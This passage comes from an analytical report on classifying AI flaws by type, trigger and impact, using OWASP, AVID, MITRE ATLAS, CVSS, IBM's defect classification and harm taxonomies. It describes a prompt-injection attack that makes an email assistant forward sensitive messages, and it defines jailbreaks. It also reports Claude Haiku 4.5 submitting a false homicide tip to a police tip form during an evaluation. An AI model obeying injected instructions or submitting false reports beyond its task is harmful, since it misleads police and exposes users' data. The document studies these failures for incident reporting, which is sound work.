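Engineers can often locate a fault before they understand it. A component field might have the values "training data", "model", "application", "search tool" and "inference engine". It helps developers send the flaw to the right team and lets them record a learned behaviour without claiming to know how the model acquired it. But it doesn't show what is wrong inside the component, and some failures come from the interaction between components that each work properly.

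Paul and Nandy describe such a failure in a system that answered questions from a company's documents. Systems like this convert documents and questions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and retrieve the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new embedding model but left the questions on the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search tool still returned its usual number of documents and the language model wrote fluent answers from them, so no one investigated until nine days later, after a user complained.

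No single component was broken. A developer could restore the old document index, convert the questions with the new model, or add a checkpoint that blocks retrieved documents when their similarity is too low. Paul and Nandy tested such a checkpoint on an experimental system with a threshold of 0.62, and it would presumably have caught this failure. An ODC user might record an interface defect if the developer converted the questions, but a checking defect if the developer added the checkpoint. The mismatch between the two embedding models is the better description because it stays the same whichever repair the developer chooses.

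To capture failures like this one, Paul and Nandy sorted their incidents by the boundary between components where the failure began. They gathered 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers coded each incident and reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences. Paul and Nandy identified 23 failure modes in five groups: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), orchestration, meaning the coordination of steps (28), and integration (24).

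The groups are clear enough, but the modes inside them are of different kinds. "Index drift", where the stored embeddings have gone stale, is a fault, "context poisoning via injection" is an attack, and "hallucination under noisy context" is a behaviour. The hallucination mode accounts for 12 incidents (8%) and counts as a generation failure, but Paul and Nandy observe that language models invent more when the search tool returns irrelevant documents. If all 12 cases began with bad retrieval, the retrieval group would grow from 38 incidents to 50, a third of the total, and the generation group would shrink to 19. That difference could change which part of its system a company decides to improve.

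### Classifying by remedy

A third option is to record what someone did about the flaw, without claiming what the fault was. Remedies are fairly easy to establish, and over time the records could show which ones last. The records also show who can act. In its list of AI risks, Google says "who can mitigate" each one, distinguishing the companies that create models from those that use them.

However, the remedy may depend on which parts of the system each party controls. Shao and colleagues counted a failure as an integration failure only if changing how the components interact could reduce it, without retraining the model or altering other companies' software. This test is practical for application builders, who usually can't retrain the model, but a model developer might reasonably call the same behaviour a model flaw. NVIDIA argues that statistical behaviours such as bias and the memorising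 of training data are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition, and that application design has to mitigate them. That may often be sensible advice, but a problem that people can contain in the application did not necessarily arise there.

Public reports contain much more about responses than about repairs. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses. The researchers used the language model GPT-5-mini to search 9,705 news articles, collected by the OECD, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, for any action that someone reportedly took. It found actions in 6,893 of them. The researchers started from an existing list of 23 kinds of mitigation, drawn from published safety frameworks, and added nine that appeared in the news, including withdrawing a feature, suing, paying compensation and denying responsibility.

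GPT-5-mini then gave each article up to five of these 32 labels, and the researchers checked 300 of the classified texts by hand. About 40% of the 23,994 labels assigned belonged to the nine new kinds, so the earlier list had left out much of what people do after an AI incident. The totals are by article, so a widely covered incident can count more than an obscure one.

Few of these responses are fixes in IBM's sense of a change to the product that corrects the defect. One article in the collection was about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels, stopped running advertisements on over 3.5 million videos, and began using machine learning to find the most harmful material. Removing channels dealt only with particular videos. The automatic detection did change the system, but we can't tell from it why the app had been showing such videos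 to children.

Air Canada took the more drastic step of suspending its chatbot, which had given wrong information about refunds and cost the airline US$482 plus legal expenses. The suspension prevented further errors but didn't identify the one that had occurred. A company that denies responsibility may change nothing.

Some articles probably describe real corrections. But even the technical labels, such as "model alignment" and "safety engineering", cover broad kinds of measures, and journalists may never hear about an engineer's repair. The labels make sense as a separate response field, which could show, for example, how often companies withdraw a system after an incident. They would mislead as a substitute for type, because an apology or a lawsuit can follow almost any fault.

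### The OWASP Top 10

The FLARE-AI form uses categories drawn from OWASP's lists, so it matters what kind of categories they are. OWASP published its current list for language model applications in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the ten entries, and the right-hand column below gives the most natural reading of each.

| Entry in 2026 | What it mainly names |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | An attack method, though ordinary users can also cause it |
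| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | A harm |
| 3. Excessive agency | A design fault |
| 4. Supply chain | The origin of a faulty part |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | An attack method |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | A missing limit on the use of resources |
| 7. Misinformation | A behaviour, and often a harm |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | A disclosure that helps with other attacks |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | A component |
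| 10. Improper output handling | A fault, typically missing checks on the model's output |

One incident can match several entries. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the previous edition's text for that entry, describes an assistant that summarises a person's email using an add-on that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker emails the person instructions for the model, which follows them by searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds. This incident fits three entries, because the attacker used prompt injection, the design gave the assistant excessive agency, and the harm was the disclosure of sensitive information.

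OWASP suggests three ways to prevent this attack: use an add-on that can only read mail, give it read-only permission, or make the user approve every outgoing message. All three reduce what the assistant can do, and none makes the model better at resisting injected instructions, so in this case recording the fix would identify the type as excessive agency. OWASP's text already separates type, trigger and impact, since it treats prompt injection as a common trigger of excessive agency and discusses the impacts separately, but its single list of ten names mixes these fields together.

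The mixture does no harm to a developer who wants to know what to guard against. OWASP designed the list to help people set priorities, and someone building an email assistant should think about all three entries. But the mixture is a problem when people count incidents under each entry and compare the totals.

In 2026, OWASP used incident data in its ranking of LLM risks for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. The practitioners put prompt injection first. By raw incident count it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes the low count to companies defending against injection so vigorously that few clean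 examples reach a public database.

That may well be true, but the mixed list could produce the same result. ReversingLabs reported that the project took its records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built automatic classifiers to sort them. A record of the email attack might describe the leaked messages but omit the instructions that caused the leak. A classifier would then file it under disclosure instead of injection. Misinformation, which anyone can see in a published answer, moved in the opposite direction. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Recording attack method and harm in separate fields would help to distinguish the effect of good defences from that of incomplete records.

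Ordinary software has a cleaner model in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. Its entries describe weaknesses, so an attack or a harm would go elsewhere in the record. MITRE suggests that vendors use the catalogue to map each vulnerability to the weakness behind it.

### AVID's two views

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) allows several labels on one record. Its *Taxonomy Library* describes two views of the same flaw. The effect view, intended for auditors, divides problems into security, ethics and performance. The lifecycle view, intended for developers, has six stages that run from understanding the business need to deployment. AVID also records whether a vulnerability concerns a dataset, a model or a whole system, which is in effect a coarse component field.

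AVID's *Schema* applies the two views to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages. It labels Tay "ingest poisoning", "group fairness" and "toxicity" under effect, and "deployment" under lifecycle. The first label describes how people attacked the chatbot, and the next two describe the harm. "Deployment" could mean either that the attack happened after release or that someone should have prevented it at that stage. None of the four labels identifies what was wrong with Tay, such as inadequate screening of the messages it learned from.

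Several labels are still better than one, because readers looking for either toxicity or poisoning will find Tay. The mixture becomes a problem if someone counts the effect labels and reports, say, that toxicity is three times as common as poisoning. The two categories aren't alternatives, since one attack can count toward both.

AVID has since become less committed to its own taxonomy. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports and a narrower focus on general-purpose AI. For now, the database files all new submissions as reports and creates no new "vulnerability" entries, because people have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Its taxonomy is now one of several that users can apply to the same records. Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy covers everything that can go wrong, and that security teams, policy teams and engineers think in different categories. Having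 several taxonomies suits people who consult individual records but helps less with counting, because two reports of the same fault may share no label.

Many of the recent records concern conventional software faults. Their titles include "Improper Access Control" in the application Lunary and "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption" in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. These titles name a type because security specialists had already agreed on terms for such faults.

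### A type for the hospital assistant

The hospital's flaw is easier than most, since the fault is in application code. The possible labels still differ a good deal.

| Basis | Label | Who can assign it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Wrong dose late in a long conversation | The nurse, on the first day |
| Component | The application's handling of conversation history | The developer, after tracing the problem |
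| Remedy | Added a check, or rewrote the shortening step | The developer, after the repair |
| Fault | The application discards instructions that the model still needs | The developer, after confirming the diagnosis |

The last label is the best candidate for the type. Under ODC, the developer would record a missing check if she repaired the fault by adding one, but probably an incorrect algorithm if she rewrote the shortening step so that it never removed the dosing instructions. Both are good repairs of the same fault, and the label should not depend on which one she chose. The correction is still the best evidence for the type, because both repairs work by keeping the same instructions in place.

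She should confirm the diagnosis before recording it. The correct answer in a fresh conversation is weak evidence, because that conversation included the dosing instructions but was also short, and either could explain the result. A better test is to restore the instructions to the long Portuguese conversation, change nothing else, and ask for the dose repeatedly. If the answers become reliable, the missing instructions were the problem. If they are still sometimes wrong, the assistant has a second flaw, perhaps in how the model handles long texts or Portuguese, which needs its own record. Until she has run this test, she should record the type as "unknown".

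The list also needs careful wording, because more than one type can seem to fit the same flaw. Two of the 18 defect patterns that Shao and colleagues identified could fit this case. They found "exceeding LLM context limit" in 85 of the 100 applications and "insufficient history management" in 44. A developer could reasonably choose either, so a scheme containing both would need a rule for choosing. If the list had one clear value for discarded instructions, the hospital's assistant would get the same type as the travel company's assistant that forgets its refund rules, and the assistant with the out-of-date drug reference would get a different one.

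## Trigger, or what made the flaw appear

A trigger is the condition that made an existing flaw appear. The nurse can describe on the first day what was going on when the wrong dose appeared, but the developer of the hospital's assistant can't record a type until she has traced the fault. Chillarege and colleagues use a product's mix of defect types to assess how its developers built it, and its mix of triggers to assess how well they checked it.

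### Trigger, symptom, method and intent

In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make old sessions quicker to resume. When a user came back after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Anthropic explained that a bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The trigger was resuming a session after more than an hour, the type was a fault in the deletion code, and the root cause was whatever led programmers to write that fault.

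The forgetfulness was a symptom of Claude Code's bug. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) warn that people easily confuse symptoms with triggers, although a trigger activates the fault and a symptom is a sign that something has failed. The same trigger can lead to many symptoms. The bug also used up customers' usage limits faster than expected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

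One trigger can expose two flaws, as the hour's pause did, first in the design and then in the code. According to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, as reported by InfoQ (2026), returning to a very large session after an hour could already use a significant share of a user's allowance, because the system no longer had the conversation in its cache. Anthropic introduced the deletion bug while trying to reduce that usage.

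One flaw can also have two triggers. The hospital's application drops its dosing instructions when it runs out of room for text. This can happen in a long conversation, or when a patient pastes a thirty-page medical record into the first message. Someone who sorted reports of these two cases by trigger alone would miss that they concern the same flaw.

The trigger is separate from how the reporter found the flaw. A tester running an automated script and a nurse doing her job may both get the wrong dose late in a long conversation. Longpre and colleagues' checklist for comparing reporting forms included the discovery method, the attacker's tactics and the steps to reproduce the problem, but not the trigger. Reproduction steps often contain the trigger along with irrelevant details, so a transcript of forty messages may reproduce a failure without showing which feature of the conversation triggered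 it.

Intent is also separate from the trigger, so the malicious-actor question on the FLARE-AI form can't substitute for recording the trigger. A curious student and a criminal may paste the same jailbreak, a text written to make a model ignore its restrictions, and the trigger is the same for both. If the criminal instead gets a bomb recipe by asking a plain question, the intent is malicious but the trigger isn't a jailbreak.

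### What IBM learned from triggers

IBM's best-known trigger result concerns MVS, an operating system for its mainframe computers. Some MVS defects corrupted main storage by causing a program to overwrite memory it should not have changed. *Software defects and their impact on system availability* (Sullivan and Chillarege, 1991) examined defects reported between 1986 and 1989 and found that these did more damage on average than others. Support staff considered them particularly hard to find and fix.

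Chillarege and colleagues report that the most common triggers of these defects were boundary conditions, which are cases at the edge of what a program expects, such as an empty list or a full buffer. Many people at IBM had believed that the main trigger was timing, as when two tasks run in an unlucky order, but timing triggered only 12.4% of the defects. The belief about timing would have led IBM to test on many hardware configurations. Chillarege and colleagues expected that inspecting the code for mishandled boundaries would find more of these defects for the same money or less. They don't report a trial of the two approaches, so the saving is a forecast, but the 12.4% figure is direct evidence that timing was not the main trigger.

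Sullivan and Chillarege had not yet fully separated trigger from type. They listed boundary conditions and allocation management together as "causes" of the corruption. In later ODC terms, boundary conditions are a trigger and allocation management is closer to a type.

Chillarege and colleagues also compared two IBM database products over about three years of customer use. Most triggers for DB2, the younger product, involved heavy workloads or stress, while those for IMS were spread much more evenly. They thought DB2 was probably still being used in new environments while IMS had a more settled workload. With only two products, age is hard to separate from other differences. Either way, a stress test that suited DB2 would have addressed a smaller part of IMS's problems.

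Triggers work differently in a design review, where no program is running. *On the evaluation of software inspections and tests*, an IBM conference paper, defines them by the skills the inspector used to find the defect. For example, checking whether a design works with other products ("lateral compatibility") takes knowledge of those products, while checking a document for missing details may take little experience.

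In one IBM review, the product had to interact heavily with others, yet reviewers found no interface defects through the lateral compatibility trigger. Either the design was excellent or nobody had checked it properly. Chillarege and colleagues looked at who had taken part and found that the team lacked experience across products, so a second review followed. They could not have identified this gap from a total defect count. They don't give the second review's results, so we don't know how many defects the first team missed.

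In the largest of these studies to publish its breakdown, Chillarege and Bassin classified 2,770 faults reported in an operating system over the two years after its release. They worked from customers' failure reports, which usually described the circumstances well enough because support staff needed them to recreate the failure. About a quarter of the faults (720) had triggers that belong to system test, and the rest had triggers associated with reviews or function test. These proportions depend on how the researchers assigned triggers to activities. For instance, they counted every "rare situation" as something a reviewer should have caught, though a tester might have found some of them. Still, the result makes it hard to blame most escaped faults on system test.

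The triggers also peaked at different times. Startup problems and failures to work with customers' older applications appeared soon after release. Failures involving other new products peaked almost a year later, and those caused by heavy workloads came mostly in the second year. Few failures in the first quarter are therefore poor evidence that a product can handle heavy workloads.

### A test process that ran late

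In *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, Chillarege and Ram Prasad (2002) used triggers to find out why testing of a web-based business application had taken so long. The test log held about 1,000 defects from 200 days. During the first 40 days, up to 70% of the defects blocked further testing until someone fixed them.

More than half of the defects had the trigger "coverage", meaning a tester had used one function in a straightforward way. Most others appeared when a tester varied the inputs to one function. Few required a sequence of functions or an interaction between them. Programmers could have caught many of the simple defects by inspecting the code or testing each unit before handing it over. Instead, a basic function would fail and block every test that relied on it. Chillarege and Ram Prasad concluded that weak inspection and unit testing had slowed the testers down, and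 that better inspection might halve the next test cycle.

The share of coverage defects fell over the three stages while the share found by varying inputs rose, which the researchers took as evidence that the product was becoming more stable. Few defects had "design conformance" or "logic" triggers. The researchers credited good design work, but their own list classes both as review triggers, so a test log would contain few of them anyway. They also warned that the absence of workload and stress triggers might mean trouble after release. That seems sensible, because testers who never strain a system can't learn how it behaves under strain, but the study has no customer data to confirm it.

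### Comparing testing with use

Chillarege and colleagues thought that the triggers found in system test should ideally resemble those found by customers. A trigger that is common in use but rare in testing indicates a gap in testing. In *Use of software triggers to evaluate software process effectiveness*, Bassin and Santhanam (1997) applied trigger analysis to nearly 30,000 fault records from two products, partly to learn how customers used the software.

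The figures below are invented. They show distinct flaws, not reports, in an AI assistant that can search the web.

| Trigger | Found in testing | Found after release |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | 110 (55%) | 8 (10%) |
| Unusual but ordinary input | 50 (25%) | 24 (30%) |
| Long conversation | 4 (2%) | 28 (35%) |
| Content returned by a tool | 20 (10%) | 12 (15%) |
| Other | 16 (8%) | 8 (10%) |
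| Total | 200 | 80 |

Long conversations triggered 2% of the flaws found in testing and 35% of those found after release, so the developer should start by finding out how many long conversations the testers held. If they held only ten, they need to hold more. If they held thousands, they failed to notice the errors that long conversations triggered, and the developer needs a better way of checking the answers.

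The fall in adversarial flaws from 55% to 10% is harder to interpret. Testers may have found most of them before release, or attackers may have found many and not reported them. That row isn't enough reason for the developer to cut attack testing.

Claude Code's bug fits the pattern of flaws with triggers that testers seldom encounter. Automated tests don't need to sit idle for an hour, but programmers leave sessions open all day. The software developer Simon Willison had 11 open when he read Anthropic's explanation of the bug. The news site devtake reported in *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* that the bug got past code review, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product because it appeared only in stale sessions.

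A team can make such a comparison without waiting for customers. Projects in IBM's storage division wrote down in advance what share of defects they expected each trigger to expose at each stage. Messmore's *Process Metamorphosis in IBM SSD-SSD* gives an example plan for function test in which simple uses of single functions account for 70% of the expected defects, recovery from errors for 5%, and heavy workload for none. Anyone reading that plan could object to the omission of heavy workload before testing began.

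### Trigger values for AI

IBM's values don't transfer directly to AI, because "hardware configuration" matters less to most AI reports than the language of the conversation. Seven values cover many of the conditions under which AI flaws appear.

| Value | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | A text built to make the model ignore its restrictions | Ordinary users can stumble on similar wording |
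| Unusual ordinary input | A dose written in an obsolete unit | What counts as unusual depends on what the developer expected |
| Conversation length | Instructions disappear late in a chat | One long document can have the same effect |
| Language | A safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Portuguese | Translation also changes wording and length |
| Content returned by a tool | A misleading search result | Someone may have planted it |
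| Model or instruction update | A new model writes dates differently, and old code misreads them | The update may have created the flaw |
| System load | A busy search tool times out, and the model answers without it | Outsiders can't usually see the load |

The list fails IBM's requirement that exactly one value fit each case. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent obeys them, both "adversarial input" and "content returned by a tool" apply. The simplest rule is to use "adversarial input" for anything built to make the system fail, however it arrived, and to record the route in a separate field. "Content returned by a tool" would then cover only material that nobody designed as an attack. To find every flaw triggered through a tool, analysts would have to search the route field.

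"Model or instruction update" needs a stricter rule. An update is a trigger only if it exposed a flaw that was already there, as in the example of the dates. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it made Claude worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Users first noticed the problem after this update, but the update was not a trigger because it had introduced the flaw. A reporter can seldom tell whether an update introduced a flaw or exposed one, so she can give the date and model version and let the developer decide.

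Those details also help separate overlapping flaws. Anthropic made three damaging changes that spring, including the deletion bug and the instruction about wordiness. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Reports that included the date, the model and whether the session had been idle might have let Anthropic split the complaints into groups sooner.

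The deletion bug reveals a larger gap in the list, since none of the seven values describes resuming a session after a pause. IBM's nearest value is "restart", which covers failures that appear when a system starts again after a shutdown or breakdown. An AI list needs a similar value, and more cases would probably reveal other gaps.

The list of triggers also needs "unknown" and "no special condition". "No special condition" would apply when a plain question in a short conversation gets a bad answer. IBM called its equivalent "normal mode", and Chillarege and Bassin found that field reports that seemed to fit it almost always matched a review trigger too. They advised teams that saw many such defects in system test to go back to earlier checks before release. An AI developer could respond to a large "no special condition" group the same way.

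### MITRE ATLAS and attacks

MITRE ATLAS provides a ready-made vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as gaining access to a system or taking data out of it. Techniques are closer to triggers than tactics are, because a technique such as planting an instruction describes the condition that made the system misbehave rather than what the attacker wanted.

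ATLAS can therefore supply more detailed values once someone has chosen "adversarial input". It can't serve as the whole trigger field, because no one attacked the hospital or the users who resumed their Claude Code sessions. If a form offered only ATLAS values, people reporting accidental failures would have to leave the field blank or invent an attack. An analyst might then conclude that attacks trigger nearly all AI flaws.

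### Flaws that appear only in some runs

Some bugs in ordinary software are hard to reproduce. Engineers sometimes call these Mandelbugs, as opposed to Bohrbugs, which reproduce reliably. Chillarege (2011) used triggers to estimate that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20% to 40% of the bugs in one product in customer use. Intermittent failure is a routine possibility with language models, because they usually choose their words partly at random. The same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, even if nothing else has changed.

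The trigger field is more useful when it records a condition that raises the failure rate than when it records chance, which applies to almost every flaw in a model's output. If an assistant gives a wrong dose in 1 of 50 short conversations and 20 of 50 long ones, length is a trigger even though most long conversations go well.

To estimate a rate, a developer needs four things from the report:

- the model version, because attempts made before and after a change may not belong together;
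- the settings, including any hidden instructions the reporter knows of, the tools available and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is;
- the number of attempts, each in a fresh conversation unless the conversation itself is the trigger;
- the number of failures, with the rule for deciding what counted as one.

The reporter should leave the failure that first caught her attention out of her count, because she began counting only after it happened. Including it makes the flaw look more frequent than it is.

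A failure rate estimated from a few attempts is very uncertain. Three failures in 20 attempts give a rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. A developer who tries to reproduce a flaw with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of seeing no failure in 20 attempts, and might wrongly close the report as "cannot reproduce".

The FLARE-AI form has an optional field for statistical evidence, but Longpre and colleagues' sample report describes the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon". They also describe a more demanding approach used at DEF CON 32, a hackers' conference, where participants in a public test of AI systems prepared statistically valid reports and a panel settled disputes.

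Some recipients set a minimum reproduction rate. OpenAI (2026) rewards reports that an attacker's text can hijack its AI agents only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of reports, but it would be a bad way to decide which flaws to record. An attack that works one time in ten has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts, and an attacker can often try again.

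### The hospital assistant's trigger

The nurse's conversation was unusual in two ways, its length and its use of Portuguese. The developer can separate their effects by asking for the same dose in short and long conversations, in English and Portuguese, with 50 attempts at each combination. Suppose the assistant fails in none of the short English conversations, 1 of the short Portuguese ones, 19 of the long English ones and 31 of the long Portuguese ones. Then length is clearly a trigger, and using Portuguese seems to make failure more likely.

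Portuguese may matter only because it makes the conversation longer. Models process text in small units called tokens, and the same conversation often takes more tokens in Portuguese than in English, so the application may drop its instructions sooner. The developer should repeat the long conversations with the same number of tokens in each language. If the difference between the languages disappears, she should record "conversation length" as the trigger. If it remains, Portuguese may be triggering a second flaw.

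The nurse can't run these tests and shouldn't have to choose between the two values. She can report that the conversation was long and in Portuguese, and include the session identifier if the application shows one. The FLARE-AI form has an optional field for this identifier, which a developer can use to find the conversation in the logs and count the tokens.

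## Impact, or what harm was done or could be done

The nurse can record part of the impact on the first day, because she knows that a wrong dose can injure a patient even if she doesn't know what triggered the error. A full answer covers the kind of harm, how bad it is, how many people it affects, and whether it happened or only could have.

### What a single score hides

Suppose the nurse catches a dose that could have killed the patient, and the travel company's assistant, which forgets its refund rules in long chats, costs 6,000 customers about $3 each. Someone rates each case from 0 to 4 on three scales, with harm to thousands of people rated 2, and adds up the ratings.

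| | Wrong dose, caught in time | Wrong refund advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Physical | Financial |
| Actual severity | 0 | 1 |
| Possible severity | 4 | 1 |
| Number of people harmed | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

The totals are equal, but the hospital should stop the assistant from answering dosing questions tonight, while the travel company can send out refunds next week. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If possible severity counts double, the wrong dose scores 8 and the refunds score 5, but a flaw that had moderately injured thousands of people would also score 8. A team with one queue can calculate a priority from the separate ratings, as long as it keeps those ratings so that someone else can weigh them differently.

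The number of people affected also needs care, because many people may be exposed to a flaw and few harmed by it, and the number of reports measures neither. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is still no settled way to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments.

"Potential harm" can mean harm that was narrowly avoided, as when a patient almost took the wrong dose, or harm that the same flaw could still cause to other patients. A record labeled only "potential harm" doesn't show which is meant.

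Lawmakers treat possible harm unevenly, even within one statute. Sidhu and colleagues quote California's SB 53, which counts the theft of a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. But if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the law counts that as an incident even when nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

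### The harm taxonomies in use

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced the first harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database and applied it to every incident then in the database (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*). The taxonomy had a single severity scale, and the database still shows the definitions. "Severe" harm meant that a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", or that financial, political or other interests suffered significant disruption across a region or country. A death, a near miss and a national political disruption could therefore all get the same rating.

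CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which people cannot observe directly. CSET expects data on tangible harm to be more consistent because such harm is easier to detect. The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports 214 incidents classified under the framework. The database still uses it alongside other taxonomies.

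The OECD's definition of an incident, which it also uses in its common reporting framework, lists four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

AIAAIC, whose list of harms influenced the FLARE-AI form, offers much finer categories. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These contain 69 specific harms. An annotator can choose several for one incident and marks each as actual or potential.

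Allowing several values makes sense for harm, because one event can injure a patient and also expose her medical history, but the totals then count harms rather than incidents. AIAAIC's list also has no severity scale, so a bruise and a broken spine both count as "bodily injury". Abercrombie and colleagues report more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents during development, but only members of the working group had tested the taxonomy, so it was unclear how well outsiders could use it.

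MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each kind of harm separately on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", so a small financial loss doesn't lower the rating for a serious injury. It began with ten kinds of harm based on CSET's taxonomy and now has 13, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*.

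A language model classifies the incidents, which makes that scale possible. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes how the model first identifies the harms in an incident's reports, then rates the severity of each. When TIME covered the tool, its developers had not yet fully validated it. MIT also warns that rating incidents one at a time misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. The "Negligible" label includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so users can't tell minor harm from none.

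### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, Claude used the form to report having seen "someone matching the description" in the area, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

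The table applies the wording of four schemes to this case. The classifications are reasonable readings of the definitions, not entries from the databases.

| Scheme | Classification of the tip |
|---|---|
| OECD | Probably a hazard, because none of the four kinds of harm occurred |
| CSET's early severity scale | "Negligible" if the tip could only have wasted a little time; "minor" or worse if it nearly damaged someone's civil liberties |
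| AIAAIC | "Breach of ethics/values/norms" (actual); perhaps "information degradation" (potential) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | "Negligible" for all 13 kinds of harm |

AIAAIC's scheme is the only one of the four that could record an actual harm here, because its definition of a breach of norms includes perceived violations, and the police clearly perceived one. The potential harm is harder to classify. Abercrombie and colleagues count a harm as potential if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur. The tip was unlikely to mislead anyone once the site had filtered it out, so a strict annotator would leave that harm out. MIT's rating is fair as a measure of reported harm, but it would give someone searching the tracker for serious near misses no reason to look at this case.

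Anthropic and the police described the impact very differently. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the cases found so far "had minimal real-world impact". This judgement covered four groups of behaviour, including the bogus tip to police and running commands on a server through a software flaw. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, they acknowledged that their own safeguards had limited the impact but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person who knew something about a homicide.

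The two sides nearly agree on the actual harm. The police were more concerned about what a false tip could do. A detective might have spent hours on it or, at worst, treated it as support for suspecting an innocent person. The worst case seems unlikely for such a vague message, especially since Claude left the name and contact fields blank, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported. But the spam filter wasn't Anthropic's, and Anthropic can't count on every website having one.

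The delay belongs in a separate field from impact. Landymore gives 28 September as the date when Anthropic found the tip, and Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). So 72 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and another nine before it told the police. Recording the dates of the tip, its discovery and the notification would show this better than any severity rating, and would direct attention to Anthropic's monitoring. A delay can still make the impact worse. If a detective had been following the false lead, each week of delay would have wasted more work.

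### How software security scores severity

Security teams commonly rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions. Four cover where the attack can come from, how complex it is, what access it needs, and whether another person has to do something for it to work. The fifth, "scope", is whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. The last three cover how badly the attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula converts the answers into the score, and 9.0 or more is "critical".

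FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity, not risk, and that users should consider other factors, including the threat of injury. For example, suppose anyone can reach the hospital assistant online without an account or other obstacles, and the damage doesn't spread to other systems. If an assessor decides that a wrong dose doesn't affect the system's integrity, the flaw scores 0.0. If she decides it causes a low loss of integrity, the flaw scores 5.3 (medium), and if a high loss, 7.5 (high). The formula doesn't take the drug into account, so each score would be the same for a vitamin as for a blood thinner.

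*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that critics had already raised this problem with medical devices. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, drops Scope and adds optional ratings for human safety. But CVSS still assumes an attacker, and the hospital's patient was only asking about her medicine. A severity score for AI flaws would need to account for accidents, harm to people outside the computer system, and failures that happen in only some conversations.

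It would then face the frequent disagreement between assessors that CVSS has not overcome in ordinary software. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four vulnerabilities each, from a set of eight. On the Scope metric, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other for every vulnerability the researchers analysed, and the agreement coefficients were below 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

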